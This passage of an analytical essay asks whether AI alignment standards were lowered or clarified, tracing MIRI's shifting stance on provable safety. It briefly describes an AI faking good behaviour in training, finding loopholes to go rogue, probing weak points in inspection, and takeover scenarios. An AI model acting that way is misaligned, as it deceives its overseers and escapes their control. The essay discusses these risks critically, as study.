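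As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares would also start with a "corrigible" AI, one with imperfect values that nevertheless doesn't go rogue, rather than an AI that people could trust to run the universe unsupervised. Since they are two of the field's best-known pessimists, this is good evidence that researchers could set aside complete alignment as a first target for reasons other than wishful thinking. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the attempt to build even a corrigible AI to fail.

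Carlsmith lists several ways it could go wrong. An AI might find a plan that technically respects its scruples and still amounts to going rogue. It might fake good behaviour in training. Its good behaviour might also fail to carry over to the first situation in which a mistake is fatal, and alien motives would make that harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs of this kind, and if people have to do it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to something better. (He was about to start work at Anthropic, and said that he spoke only for himself.)

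Carlsmith also has to explain how people would manage without an AI that already has the right values. In his notes, he suggests that an honest question-answering AI is probably enough. People could ask it the questions that coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to settle, then use the answers to decide which actions to allow other AIs to take. Dai objected that Carlsmith had relied on a theory of what moral values are to argue that alignment needs no great philosophical achievement. If the theory is correct, it is itself such an achievement, and if it is wrong, humanity will have risked the universe on a mistake. Carlsmith later wrote an essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, on the importance of AIs that can do this sort of thinking, so he still needed some of the philosophical work he had hoped to do without, though in a different form.

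Other readers thought that exact values were necessary because people can't stay in charge for long. One argued that when any player can multiply its own intelligence and hide what it is doing, the most vicious player eventually wins. The least bad option would then be to hand control to a being better than humans, and that being's values would have to be right. Carlsmith considers it a last resort to let AIs take over and try to make sure that this is somehow all right. He can leave complete alignment out of the standard only if people have some other way to keep the world stable, but his definition also leaves out near-term safety, which would cover that.

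### Bridges, aircraft and reactors

Carlsmith's definition describes an outcome and doesn't specify how sure anyone must be of reaching it. His notes say that strictly speaking "no verification is necessary", because success depends on whether the AI is in fact safe. That is true of the outcome, but a developer deciding whether to switch the system on has only the evidence to go by. Carlsmith agrees that verification matters, but he doesn't think anyone should aim to "prove" or "guarantee" safety. The best support for this view comes from how engineers treat other dangerous machines.

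Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. One of their main questions for AI is "How good does it have to be?", which assumes that it need not be perfect. Engineers of such systems set out what the system should do and look for hazards, circumstances in which the system and its surroundings could together cause harm, such as an aircraft pitching its nose down without a command. They then limit how often each kind of failure may happen and add layers of defence so that no single fault can lead to catastrophe. In the nuclear industry, a "design basis" specifies the worst external conditions a plant must withstand.

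If anything that can kill people had to be certain never to fail, nobody could have approved a bridge, an airliner or a reactor. A reactor can meet its design basis and still face an earthquake worse than its designers allowed for, and rating a bridge for 30 tons doesn't guarantee that it will never fall. Even a mathematical proof of an AI's safety would rest on assumptions about the world. On this view, people who asked for a guarantee misunderstood what engineers mean by "safe", and asking instead for a level of risk supported by argument corrected the mistake.

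The argument supports a different kind of standard, but not a loose one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that aviation requires some failures to be "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". A comparable rule for AI would require that no catastrophe be expected across all copies of a model for as long as anyone ran it. A developer who adopted the method without this strictness would have lowered the standard.

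In posts from 2021 quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He wanted someone to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. A reader of the same post pointed out that developers now do much of this for chatbots, with long documents on what a model should do when someone asks for medical advice or a bioweapon. But the reader agreed with the post that the lessons of high-reliability engineering are hard to apply to far more capable AI.

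One difficulty with the comparison to engineering is that engineers know what their materials can bear. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod, which a manufacturer can rate for a certain load, time and temperature and then test against those limits. Language models have no comparable limits, and people keep finding new kinds of failure in them. Engineers also commonly add a safety margin by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to double in an AI. An AI with hostile aims might also look for weak points in its inspection, so the security checks that organisations use against disloyal employees may be a closer model than the tests they run on parts.

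The other difficulty is that engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts the extinction risk, told Time that airliners took decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering, and that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet in 1960. Time's editors added a note about the trial and error behind that record. Engineers could learn from crashes because most people were not on the plane. Where developers can still recover from an AI's failure, LeCun's comparison is fair and justifies accepting some risk while they learn. But the first AI that could kill everyone would need to be as reliable as a mature airliner, without the crashes that taught engineers how to make airliners reliable.

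### Unnecessary or only hard

People who hold this view have to show that each requirement researchers dropped was unnecessary, not just hard to meet, because a very hard requirement can still be the only thing that prevents a disaster. Researchers often drop a requirement for both reasons. Carlsmith sets aside the AI with perfect values partly because building it may be much harder than building one that follows instructions safely, and partly because he doubts that a perfectly benevolent AI dictator is clearly an ideal result. If the difficulty were his only reason, dropping the goal would be a concession. His doubt about the goal itself, together with the claim that people can get the main benefits without it, could make it a clarification.

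If developers could have a guarantee of safety, or an AI with exactly the right values, at no extra cost and with no delay, most would take the guarantee. That shows it has some value, so defenders of the newer standards must argue that the risk left without it is small enough to accept. The engineering argument can't establish this in advance, because the remaining risk depends on the AI and on what happens if it fails.

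Safety at all scales needs a different argument. Carlsmith thinks humanity will need such safety if people keep building more powerful AIs. He thinks the first superintelligences will do the work better than humans could, or will honestly report that they can't. Jan Leike's narrower goal of aligning an AI that can take over alignment research relies on the same hope. Leaving the harder problem to such AIs is reasonable only if people can tell real help from sabotage before they act on it.

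## How a lowered standard could be told from a clarified one

Someone who has lowered a standard and someone who has clarified it may both say, "We don't need that requirement." To tell them apart, an outsider has to look at what they replaced it with and how they came to drop it. Philosophers of science have argued about similar problems with replacing vague words and repairing theories.

### When an exact term replaces a vague one

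When astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, because nobody had defined "planet" precisely enough. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Neither Eris nor Pluto met this definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses this as a simple example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one.

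Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses, but also precise, simple and fruitful (useful for stating general laws). Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, discusses one of Carnap's examples. Whether one thing is "warmer" than another depends on how they feel. Temperature mostly agrees with those feelings, but a thermometer measures it exactly, and physicists can use it in laws about gases. Carnap didn't think an explication could be correct or incorrect as a description of the old concept, which was too vague to have one exact match. On his view, it would be a mistake to reject a definition of alignment just because it differs from what people meant in 2008.

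P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this method can "change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another, which raises the question of whether it is really warm, really cold, or neither. Someone who talks only about temperature can take a reading, but still hasn't explained why both people seemed to be right. The puzzle has disappeared only because nobody can state it in the new vocabulary. On Pinder's reading, the trouble comes from giving up the old concept completely, because someone who keeps both concepts can still ask the old question.

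Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a special instrument, he said, is not evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, but the people Strawson had in mind do have questions about ordinary concepts. Whether a replacement changes the subject therefore depends on what people wanted the old concept for. W. V. Quine built this into his version of explication, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He would find out which purposes a troublesome expression served, and then serve them by other means.

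One purpose of the work on Friendly AI was to determine when it would be safe to switch on a superintelligence. Because that purpose is practical, Strawson's objection has less force here than in philosophy. If a new standard protects people from catastrophe as reliably as the old one, they lose no safety by switching to it. But Friendly AI was also meant to give humanity a good future. A standard that covers only catastrophe abandons that purpose, and unless its defenders admit this, they have changed the subject in the way Strawson complained of.

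### Repairs that predict and repairs that only protect

Scientists rarely abandon a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos defends this in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 BBC radio talk, but distinguishes good ways of keeping a theory from bad ones. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. This is a good repair if it leads to new predictions that come true, as when astronomers look where the calculation puts the unknown planet and find it. Edmond Halley, working in the same tradition, predicted the return of a comet, which came back on schedule after he and Newton had died.

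Lakatos called a series of theories "progressive" if its repairs keep producing successful new predictions and "degenerating" if they don't. His example of a degenerating series is Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. After it happened in Russia, they explained this in a way that protected the theory and predicted nothing new.

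The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts another of his examples, from geometry. A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, and mathematicians once conjectured that its corners minus its edges plus its faces always come to 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can save the formula by ruling that hollow solids are not polyhedra, and can do the same for every other exception. Eventually "polyhedron" just means a solid that fits the formula, so the formula is true by definition and uninformative. A developer could make calling a system "safe" equally uninformative by redefining the word whenever a new kind of failure turned up, so that the failure didn't count.

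Lakatos also gives some support to the view that giving up on guarantees was a clarification. Early scientists thought they had to prove their laws from facts. Lakatos traced this demand to theology, where knowledge had to be beyond doubt because a mistake could mean eternal damnation. After Newton's theory fell in the twentieth century, scientists realised that the standard had been "utopian". They gave up proof and went on doing good science. But Lakatos replaced proof with another demanding test, which was that theories should make surprising predictions that came true. A new safety standard could face a similar test, which is whether systems that pass it later behave better than systems that fail it, in situations nobody had considered when it was written.

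### How NASA's standards slipped

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the official inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's rules for certifying parts had often become less strict over time. NASA seems to have begun by certifying a main engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. It later applied this rule to components, because it replaced them so often that hardly any engine stayed the same.

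Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades. The earliest cracks turned up after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for all such blades. With the old factor of two, the limit would have been under 690 seconds. Inspectors had last seen those blades uncracked at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks might have formed well before the limit. Later experiments found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

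The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civilian aircraft engines, counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA's defenders proposed to count only a blade that had broken right through. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. The defenders argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find and replace a cracked blade before it breaks, which would make cracking a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the flight. Feynman allowed that this "may in fact be true", but objected that nobody knew well enough how fast the cracks grew.

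NASA had similarly lowered its standard for the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but hot gas had burned a third of the way through one seal's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test had shown that a seal would fail if it was cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed. On Challenger's last flight, a booster seal failed and seven people died, but the engines worked perfectly, so the outcome revealed only one of the two standards NASA had lowered.

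### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any requirement that people have dropped.

| Question | If they clarified the standard | If they lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Was the reason independent of the difficulty?** | They can give a reason that would still hold if the requirement were easy | They dropped it because they couldn't see how to meet it |
| **Did anyone show that it was unnecessary?** | They argued that people are safe without it, and answered critics | They left it unmet and stopped mentioning it |
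| **Does the new standard still fail some systems?** | It rejects some systems, including ones its authors would like to use | Everything passes, or the standard changes when something doesn't |
| **Did they fix it beforehand?** | They wrote it before they knew which systems would pass | They wrote or revised it to fit a system they already had |
| **Would the old requirement return if it became cheap?** | They would still see no need to insist on it | They would soon start insisting on it again |

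To tell whether a safety standard was lowered or clarified, it helps to look for people who rejected the dropped requirement when they had nothing to gain, or before anyone knew how hard it was to meet. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016) uses a fable by La Fontaine to explain "adaptive preferences", which people adjust to fit what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says that they are unripe. His stated reason has nothing to do with the height of the vine, so anyone who believed him would conclude that he had clarified his tastes. It is better to ask whether people who could reach the grapes also find them sour.

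An argument can be sound even if the person making it is looking for an excuse. Lakatos insisted that a theory's value depends on its support in the facts and has nothing to do with the mind that produced it. That support can also come after people have accepted the theory. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, long after they had accepted his view. Similarly, a researcher who gives up a requirement on a hunch or out of frustration may later turn out to have been right.

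The most important question is whether anyone has shown that the dropped requirement was unnecessary, because this concerns whether people are safe without it, while the other questions mostly concern how people came to drop it. NASA's defenders made the right kind of argument when they said that cracks grow slowly, but they lacked the measurements to support it.

Researchers who stop mentioning a requirement have not necessarily abandoned it. They may think everyone accepts it, know that another team has taken it on, or be writing about a weaker system that doesn't need it. Readers may also apply an argument too broadly. For example, someone may show that a chatbot is safe without a certain guarantee, and others may then repeat the conclusion about a superintelligence.

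Anyone who proposes a safety standard should be able to describe a system that it would reject. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar demand of scientific theories. He thought a theory was scientific only if its supporters were prepared to specify an observation that would refute it. Lakatos considered this too strict, since good scientists often can't say in advance what would make them give up a theory. The demand is more reasonable for a safety standard, because its purpose is to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

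A standard that has never rejected anything may still be strict. A 30-ton limit on a bridge isn't lax just because it stops no cyclists. A standard that rejects many systems may also test for the wrong thing. If it fails chatbots for rudeness but passes one that would help build a bioweapon, we can't infer anything about safety from its high failure rate.

Großmann argues that people should judge alignment against targets fixed in advance, just as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers might reasonably have called it aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to say the AI had been misaligned all along. Fixing the target in advance prevents this kind of hindsight. It also stops developers from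 looking at the results and then choosing a target that the system happens to meet, as NASA did with its limit of 1,375 seconds.

People learn from what they build, so a standard that nobody could revise would preserve early mistakes. Astronomers defined "planet" after they found Eris, because the discovery made a definition necessary. Lakatos warned against expecting "instant rationality" from a new line of research, which may take decades to prove itself. A late change is more suspect if it suits the people who make it, and much more suspect if it is one of several in a row that make the standard easier to meet. A standard set in advance can also be lax, so an early date guarantees little by itself.

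**A requirement that would return.** Mongin (1991), discussing Elster's work, explains that in the usual model of rational choice, people's preferences don't depend on which options they have. If somebody gives the fox a ladder and he eats the grapes, his low opinion of them depended on not being able to reach them. Similarly, if a dropped requirement became easy to meet, its critics might start to ask for it again. Formal proof is a real example of a requirement that is becoming easier to meet.

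Asking whether people would accept a guarantee if it were free is too broad a test for a lowered standard, because almost anyone would say yes. A better question is whether they would refuse to go ahead without it. Even then, the answer doesn't show that they were wrong to drop it. A regulator could defend leaving out a precaution while it is very expensive and requiring it once it is cheap. The precaution had some value all along, so leaving it out did lower the standard, but perhaps for a good enough reason.

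The test can also miss a standard that was in fact lowered, because people get used to going without things. Mongin asks whether a farmer who has worked in the city and then returns to the countryside does so out of habit or because he has learned which life is better. The two cases look much alike to an observer. Researchers who have worked without a requirement for ten years may sincerely not want it back, even if they gave it up only because it was hard to meet.

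### Whether there is one standard to test

All five questions assume there is a standard to compare. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues that "solved" is the wrong word for a condition that people have to keep maintaining. It also asks to whom an AI should be aligned. The candidates include individual users, shareholders, the majority of voters, the developers and some objective morality, and they conflict. For instance, users' approval helped produce a GPT-4o update so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

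The post draws on the idea of "wicked problems" from urban and social planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) wrote that problems of social policy have no solutions in the sense of definitive and objective answers. According to *Wicked Problems*, a summary of their work, such problems have no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, so planners cannot tell from the problem itself that they have finished. Their solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.

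One commenter on the post asked why an automated system that was generally competent at managing and negotiating wouldn't itself be the solution. Many researchers seem to mean this by "solving alignment". It isn't a category mistake, because an engineer might build a good marriage counsellor even though nobody can solve a marriage once and for all. The commenter admitted that such a system would also have to beat its rivals, and that many people think nobody should aim for that.

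If solutions to a wicked problem can be good or bad, then one can be better than another, and a standard can accept worse ones than it used to. Continuous management also requires standards. Central banks never finish managing an economy, but most have an inflation target. If a bank raised its target from 2% to 4%, people could sensibly ask whether it had learned something or given up. An AI developer likewise has to decide at some point whether to switch on a particular system, and needs a standard for that decision.

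The question "aligned to whom?" is a stronger objection to a standard that requires the right values than to one that requires survival. Users, shareholders, voters and developers disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them want everyone to die. Großmann responds that people can't identify catastrophic risks in advance, because in a complex society small changes interact and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. If so, a standard aimed at preventing catastrophe will miss some of the ways one could happen. That is a reason to doubt that any standard is sufficient, but people can still tell whether one standard is weaker than another.

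Großmann's point that AI may change people's values complicates the tests. Widespread use could gradually make people more willing to accept AIs that act on their own, and people who had got used to a risk might not notice that anyone had lowered a standard.

Großmann's claim that nobody can certify alignment in general rests partly on results from computer science. He cites a proof that, for the most expressive kinds of AI, no general method can decide whether a system will satisfy an alignment property on every possible input. For simpler neural networks a method exists, but in the worst case it may take impractically long. These results concern methods that must work for any system. As he accepts, they leave room for success with narrow tasks and restricted systems, and engineers can choose to build systems they can check. Even if the results did rule out a guarantee for superintelligence,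 which would explain why researchers stopped asking for one, they wouldn't show that people are safe without it.

Großmann's most serious point for both sides is that aligned systems can still do harm through their effects on each other and on society. One of his examples is software that sends police to the areas where they have recorded the most crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends even more police, even if every record is accurate. Friendly AI and Christiano's intent alignment were both standards for a single AI. If Großmann is right, such standards leave out a requirement people will need once millions of AIs deal with each other. That omission wouldn't show that anyone had lowered the standard since 2008, because the 2008 standard left it out too.

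Großmann's arguments are a good reason not to expect one verdict on "alignment" as a whole. Researchers may have given up on exact human values because the idea was confused, and on a high level of confidence because they couldn't reach it. The tests work better on one requirement at a time, applied to a stated kind of system. The kind of system also matters for continuous monitoring, Großmann's alternative, which suits harms that people can notice and repair. Where the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, developers need a standard they can apply beforehand.

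## What the early researchers actually asked for

People who took part in the early debates disagree about how high the standard originally was. Some critics say that MIRI used to demand a mathematical proof that an AI was Friendly and now denies having done so. Others say that MIRI used to treat specifying human values as a central problem, and stopped thinking it important once GPT-4 had nearly solved it. The first account would mean that the standard fell, and the second that it rose. Most of the texts survive with their dates, so readers can check both accounts against them.

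### What "provable" meant before 2010

In September 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that he valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. His reason wasn't certainty, since the axioms might still be inconsistent. He gave the example of a computer chip, whose design no known algorithm could prove correct by itself in the age of the universe, though a machine can check the proof if humans choose the intermediate steps. The comment appears in a footnote to MIRI's October 2013 post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

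Ordinary reasoning doesn't have this property. If each step of an argument had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, ten steps would all be right about 99% of the time, but ten thousand steps would all be right only about once in 22,000 tries.

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code many times. He hoped it could prove each rewrite correct, and thought this might be manageable once the AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician. The AI would then do much of the proving itself. In the comment, he doesn't ask people to prove, before they build the AI, that it will be good for humanity.

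By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned the hope into a requirement. In a December post he described programmers who understand intelligence deeply and build a mind that modifies itself with deterministic precision, through "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this "the only way I can see" to aim narrowly enough to get a Friendly AI. The proofs in that post were still about self-modification. But two months earlier he had written "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and anyone who hadn't read the mailing list would naturally take that to mean an AI that somebody had proved to be Friendly.

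Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had held the title of Director of Research at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, and he remained one of its advisers. In March 2010 he published *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a blog post about how an AI might keep its original goals while it revises itself. He called this closely related to a problem that Yudkowsky had described as "provably Friendly AI". (MIRI later searched for that exact phrase in Yudkowsky's writing and couldn't find it.) Goertzel's understanding at this point was close to what Yudkowsky had meant in 2005.

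Seven months later the idea had grown. In Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the "Scary Idea" is that anyone who moves towards advanced AI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably bring about the end of the human race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Goertzel had never seen the argument for this set out clearly, so he assembled one himself:

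1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a roughly human-like copy of them may not be good enough.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its design was provably Friendly, the result will probably be an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

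He found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. He also stressed that the premises were his summary of what people around the institute often said and wrote, not quotations. The essay is therefore good evidence of what that community believed in 2010, but weaker evidence of what the institute required.

Some people in that community did want certainty. Goertzel wrote the essay because an earlier post about his AI project had drawn many hostile comments. Commenters told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One compared going ahead without being 100% sure to committing the Holocaust, though Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct connection with the institute.

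Ben Goertzel complained that hardly anyone explained what it meant for an AI to be "provably" safe. His best guess was that mathematical arguments would imply the AI's safety, given assumptions that some responsible party, perhaps the overwhelming majority of scientists or perhaps the Singularity Institute, found reasonable. He doubted that anyone could build such an AI, because he expected any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power to be partly unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He proposed instead to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, develop a theory from the results, and only then decide whether to go further or pause.

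Goertzel's essay helps test whether anyone rejected a requirement before it became inconvenient. He rejected the requirement for proof in 2010, when nobody was close to having a superintelligence to release. But he was trying to build an AGI and would have had to stop if he had accepted the requirement, so he had an interest in rejecting it.

A LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misread Yudkowsky. In the reader's view, Yudkowsky wanted people to wait to build an AI until they understood morality well enough, much as a careful programmer finds the conceptual mistake behind a bug before changing any code. On this reading, Yudkowsky called for proof only where the AI had to preserve its values as it modified itself. Someone responded by citing the December 2008 passage about provably correct self-modifications. The reader replied that the passage describes the AI proving something to itself,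 not its designers proving anything about whether it is dangerous. This reading fits the wording better than Goertzel's does, but it still makes proof a necessary part of the plan.

### Necessary but never enough

In a 2013 post meant to end confusion about the phrase "provably friendly", MIRI argued that no proof can make an AI provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the specification might leave something out or the proof might contain a mistake. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase for this reason. They still wanted proofs, because proofs give more confidence than people could otherwise have.

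The same post then states the demand for proof more strongly than Yudkowsky is known to have done in writing. If researchers prove a Friendly AI correct, it might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." But according to a footnote, MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AGI, or think that it would need to. Perhaps only the top layer, which controls the others, would have to be simple enough for formal proof. Together, these statements mean that success requires a proof about some part of the AI, but that no proof guarantees it.

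Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a much longer record from the same month, is a transcript in which three sceptics questioned Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. The sceptics were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted such a guarantee, but only under the conditions it covers. If you draw a thousand times from a barrel whose contents don't change, and nothing goes wrong, you can be confident about the next draw, but he worried that a superintelligence would no longer be drawing from the same barrel.

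He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, and its programmers see ten thousand good results in a row. Once it is strong enough to make smiling faces directly, it covers the world in them. The AI could tell smiles from happiness all along, and only the programmers were mistaken. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI oddly brittle and doubted that anything built that way would become powerful.

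Steinhardt then asked about numbers, and Yudkowsky's answers are the closest thing in the early record to a stated confidence level. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with a 99.999% chance that the AI works, and that a Friendly AI would look like that, except that "there's a few more nines, because, why not throw on the extra effort?" He didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even 90%. But he thought that if people somehow had a sound 90% guarantee for something so complex, they could very probably raise it to 99.99999% with slightly more work.

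In 2013, Yudkowsky wanted very high confidence, but he didn't want it to come entirely from proof. He called first-order logic, the standard language of formal proofs, a poor fit for the world outside a computer chip. The AI would reason about that world with probabilities. He wanted something that always works, as theorem-proving does, only "at the core of self-modification." Muehlhauser compared the whole effort to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware.

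Yudkowsky also said that, in a mature theory of Friendly AI, people would press the "big green Run button" once a well-defined calculation showed that keeping the system under human supervision any longer would turn out worse than letting it run. This rule weighs the danger of starting against the danger of waiting, and doesn't require certainty. The danger of waiting he mentioned there was that the supervisors would make mistakes. He didn't mention rival developers.

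Much of the confusion about proof came from what MIRI published. In 2013 its best-known technical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Roughly, a formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that requires proof has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Outsiders concluded that MIRI expected to solve this and then prove its AI safe. Yudkowsky told the sceptics that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for others to work on, and because they might learn something about how minds reason about themselves. Steinhardt admitted that he had heard Yudkowsky say this several times before and had misunderstood it each time.

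In a later LessWrong exchange, a MIRI staff member gave the same explanation and said that, as far as they could tell, MIRI had never claimed to be working on provably Friendly AI. A critic suspected that MIRI had first justified its research by saying that an AI must be provably right on the first try, and had then given a different reason for the same research when people attacked that one. The dates are evidence against part of this charge. Yudkowsky had denied in 2005 that proof brings certainty, and he was already describing the research as a way to learn in October 2013. But "never claimed" is also too strong, because MIRI's founder had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" and MIRI's own post had said that nothing unproved would work.

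### The 50% bar and the plain "No"

By 2022 the requirement was gone. In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes on its website, Yudkowsky sets the bar at a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does so while explaining that he calls alignment difficult because people are not on course to get even a significant chance that anyone survives. He doesn't mean that it is difficult to prove an AI aligned, to match human values exactly or to be absolutely certain of survival. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes, and he says anybody who thinks he wants something stricter has "failed at reading comprehension".

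He chose the weakest demand he could think of to show that even this one was out of reach, and we can't infer from it how much risk he would normally accept. Still, he did say "I'll take it", and he repeated the thought in several forms, so it can't be dismissed as a figure of speech.

Two conditions make the standard stricter than the number alone. The people running the AI need "justifiable cause to believe" that it won't kill everyone, so a lucky outcome is not enough. The AI must also be powerful. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act, one that would prevent all later disasters, is using an AI to destroy every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. He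 thinks many alignment proposals fail once someone asks whether they would work on a system that powerful.

The 50% is harder to reconcile with the "few more nines" of 2013, though Yudkowsky's own view of the problem partly explains the difference. In 2013 he thought that anyone who could reach 90% could nearly always reach 99.99999%. In 2022 he thought that anyone who got the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. Both times he treated alignment as something that people either mostly understand or don't understand at all, with few stable positions in between. If he is right, almost the same designs would meet a bar of 50% as would meet a bar of 99.999%. But if there are many ways to build an AI that is somewhat likely to kill everyone, some systems that he would have rejected in 2013 would meet the lower bar.

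Yudkowsky's circumstances had also changed. In *AGI Ruin* he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. When he promised in 2008 not to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe, he was talking about his own project, and waiting seemed to be an option. A person who believes that everyone will otherwise die within a few years can rationally accept a risk that would be monstrous for someone who has time. That is a good reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't show that the old level of safety was unnecessary. Yudkowsky therefore lowered the level of confidence he required, and he says so fairly openly when he calls smaller chances of killing fewer people "a nice luxury".

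In his 2022 essay objecting to the label "AI safety", Soares doubted that anyone would be able to prove much about the AI systems that matter. He added that pushing for proofs had never seemed fruitful to him, and called it a "common misconception about MIRI" that this was a key part of its strategy.

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares answered "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the physical world works, and that it probably wouldn't be worth it even if they could get one. They approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody should be discussing whether the airbags are faulty.

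| Date | Who | What somebody would prove | Is proof necessary? | Is proof enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Yudkowsky, mailing list | That the AI's rewrites of itself are correct | He hopes for it | No |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, blog posts | That the rewrites are correct, or at least not catastrophic | Yes, he sees no other way | Not stated |
| 2010 | Goertzel, summarising others | That the AI is not dangerous | Yes | Unclear, as he complains |
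| 2013 | MIRI | Perhaps only that the top layer of control is correct | Yes | No |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky, in Open Philanthropy's transcript | That rewriting adds no fresh chance of error each time | Something like it, at the core | No |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | Nothing in particular | No, any method will do | Not discussed |
| 2022 | Soares | Probably not much | No | Not discussed |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book website | Nothing | No | No |

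The last column is consistent over twenty years. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI seems ever to have thought that a proof would make an AI certainly safe, and people who attribute that view to them are wrong. The column before it changes. Yudkowsky saw no alternative to proof in 2008, and MIRI said in 2013 that an unproved Friendly AI definitely wouldn't work, but by 2022 both Yudkowsky and Soares were content to do without proof. Soares may well be right that he personally never favoured proofs. But as a description of MIRI's earlier strategy, the view he calls a "misconception" is close to what MIRI itself published in 2013.

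The reason on the book's website can't explain the change, because MIRI already knew in 2013 that a proof might not capture everything that matters in the real world, and it demanded proof anyway. It's more likely that the change came because AI turned out differently from what Yudkowsky had expected. He had pictured programmers who understood the AI they built and an AI that edited its own code precisely, and proofs about code would be useful in that setting. Developers instead trained enormous networks whose workings they could barely understand. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because deep learning is so opaque.

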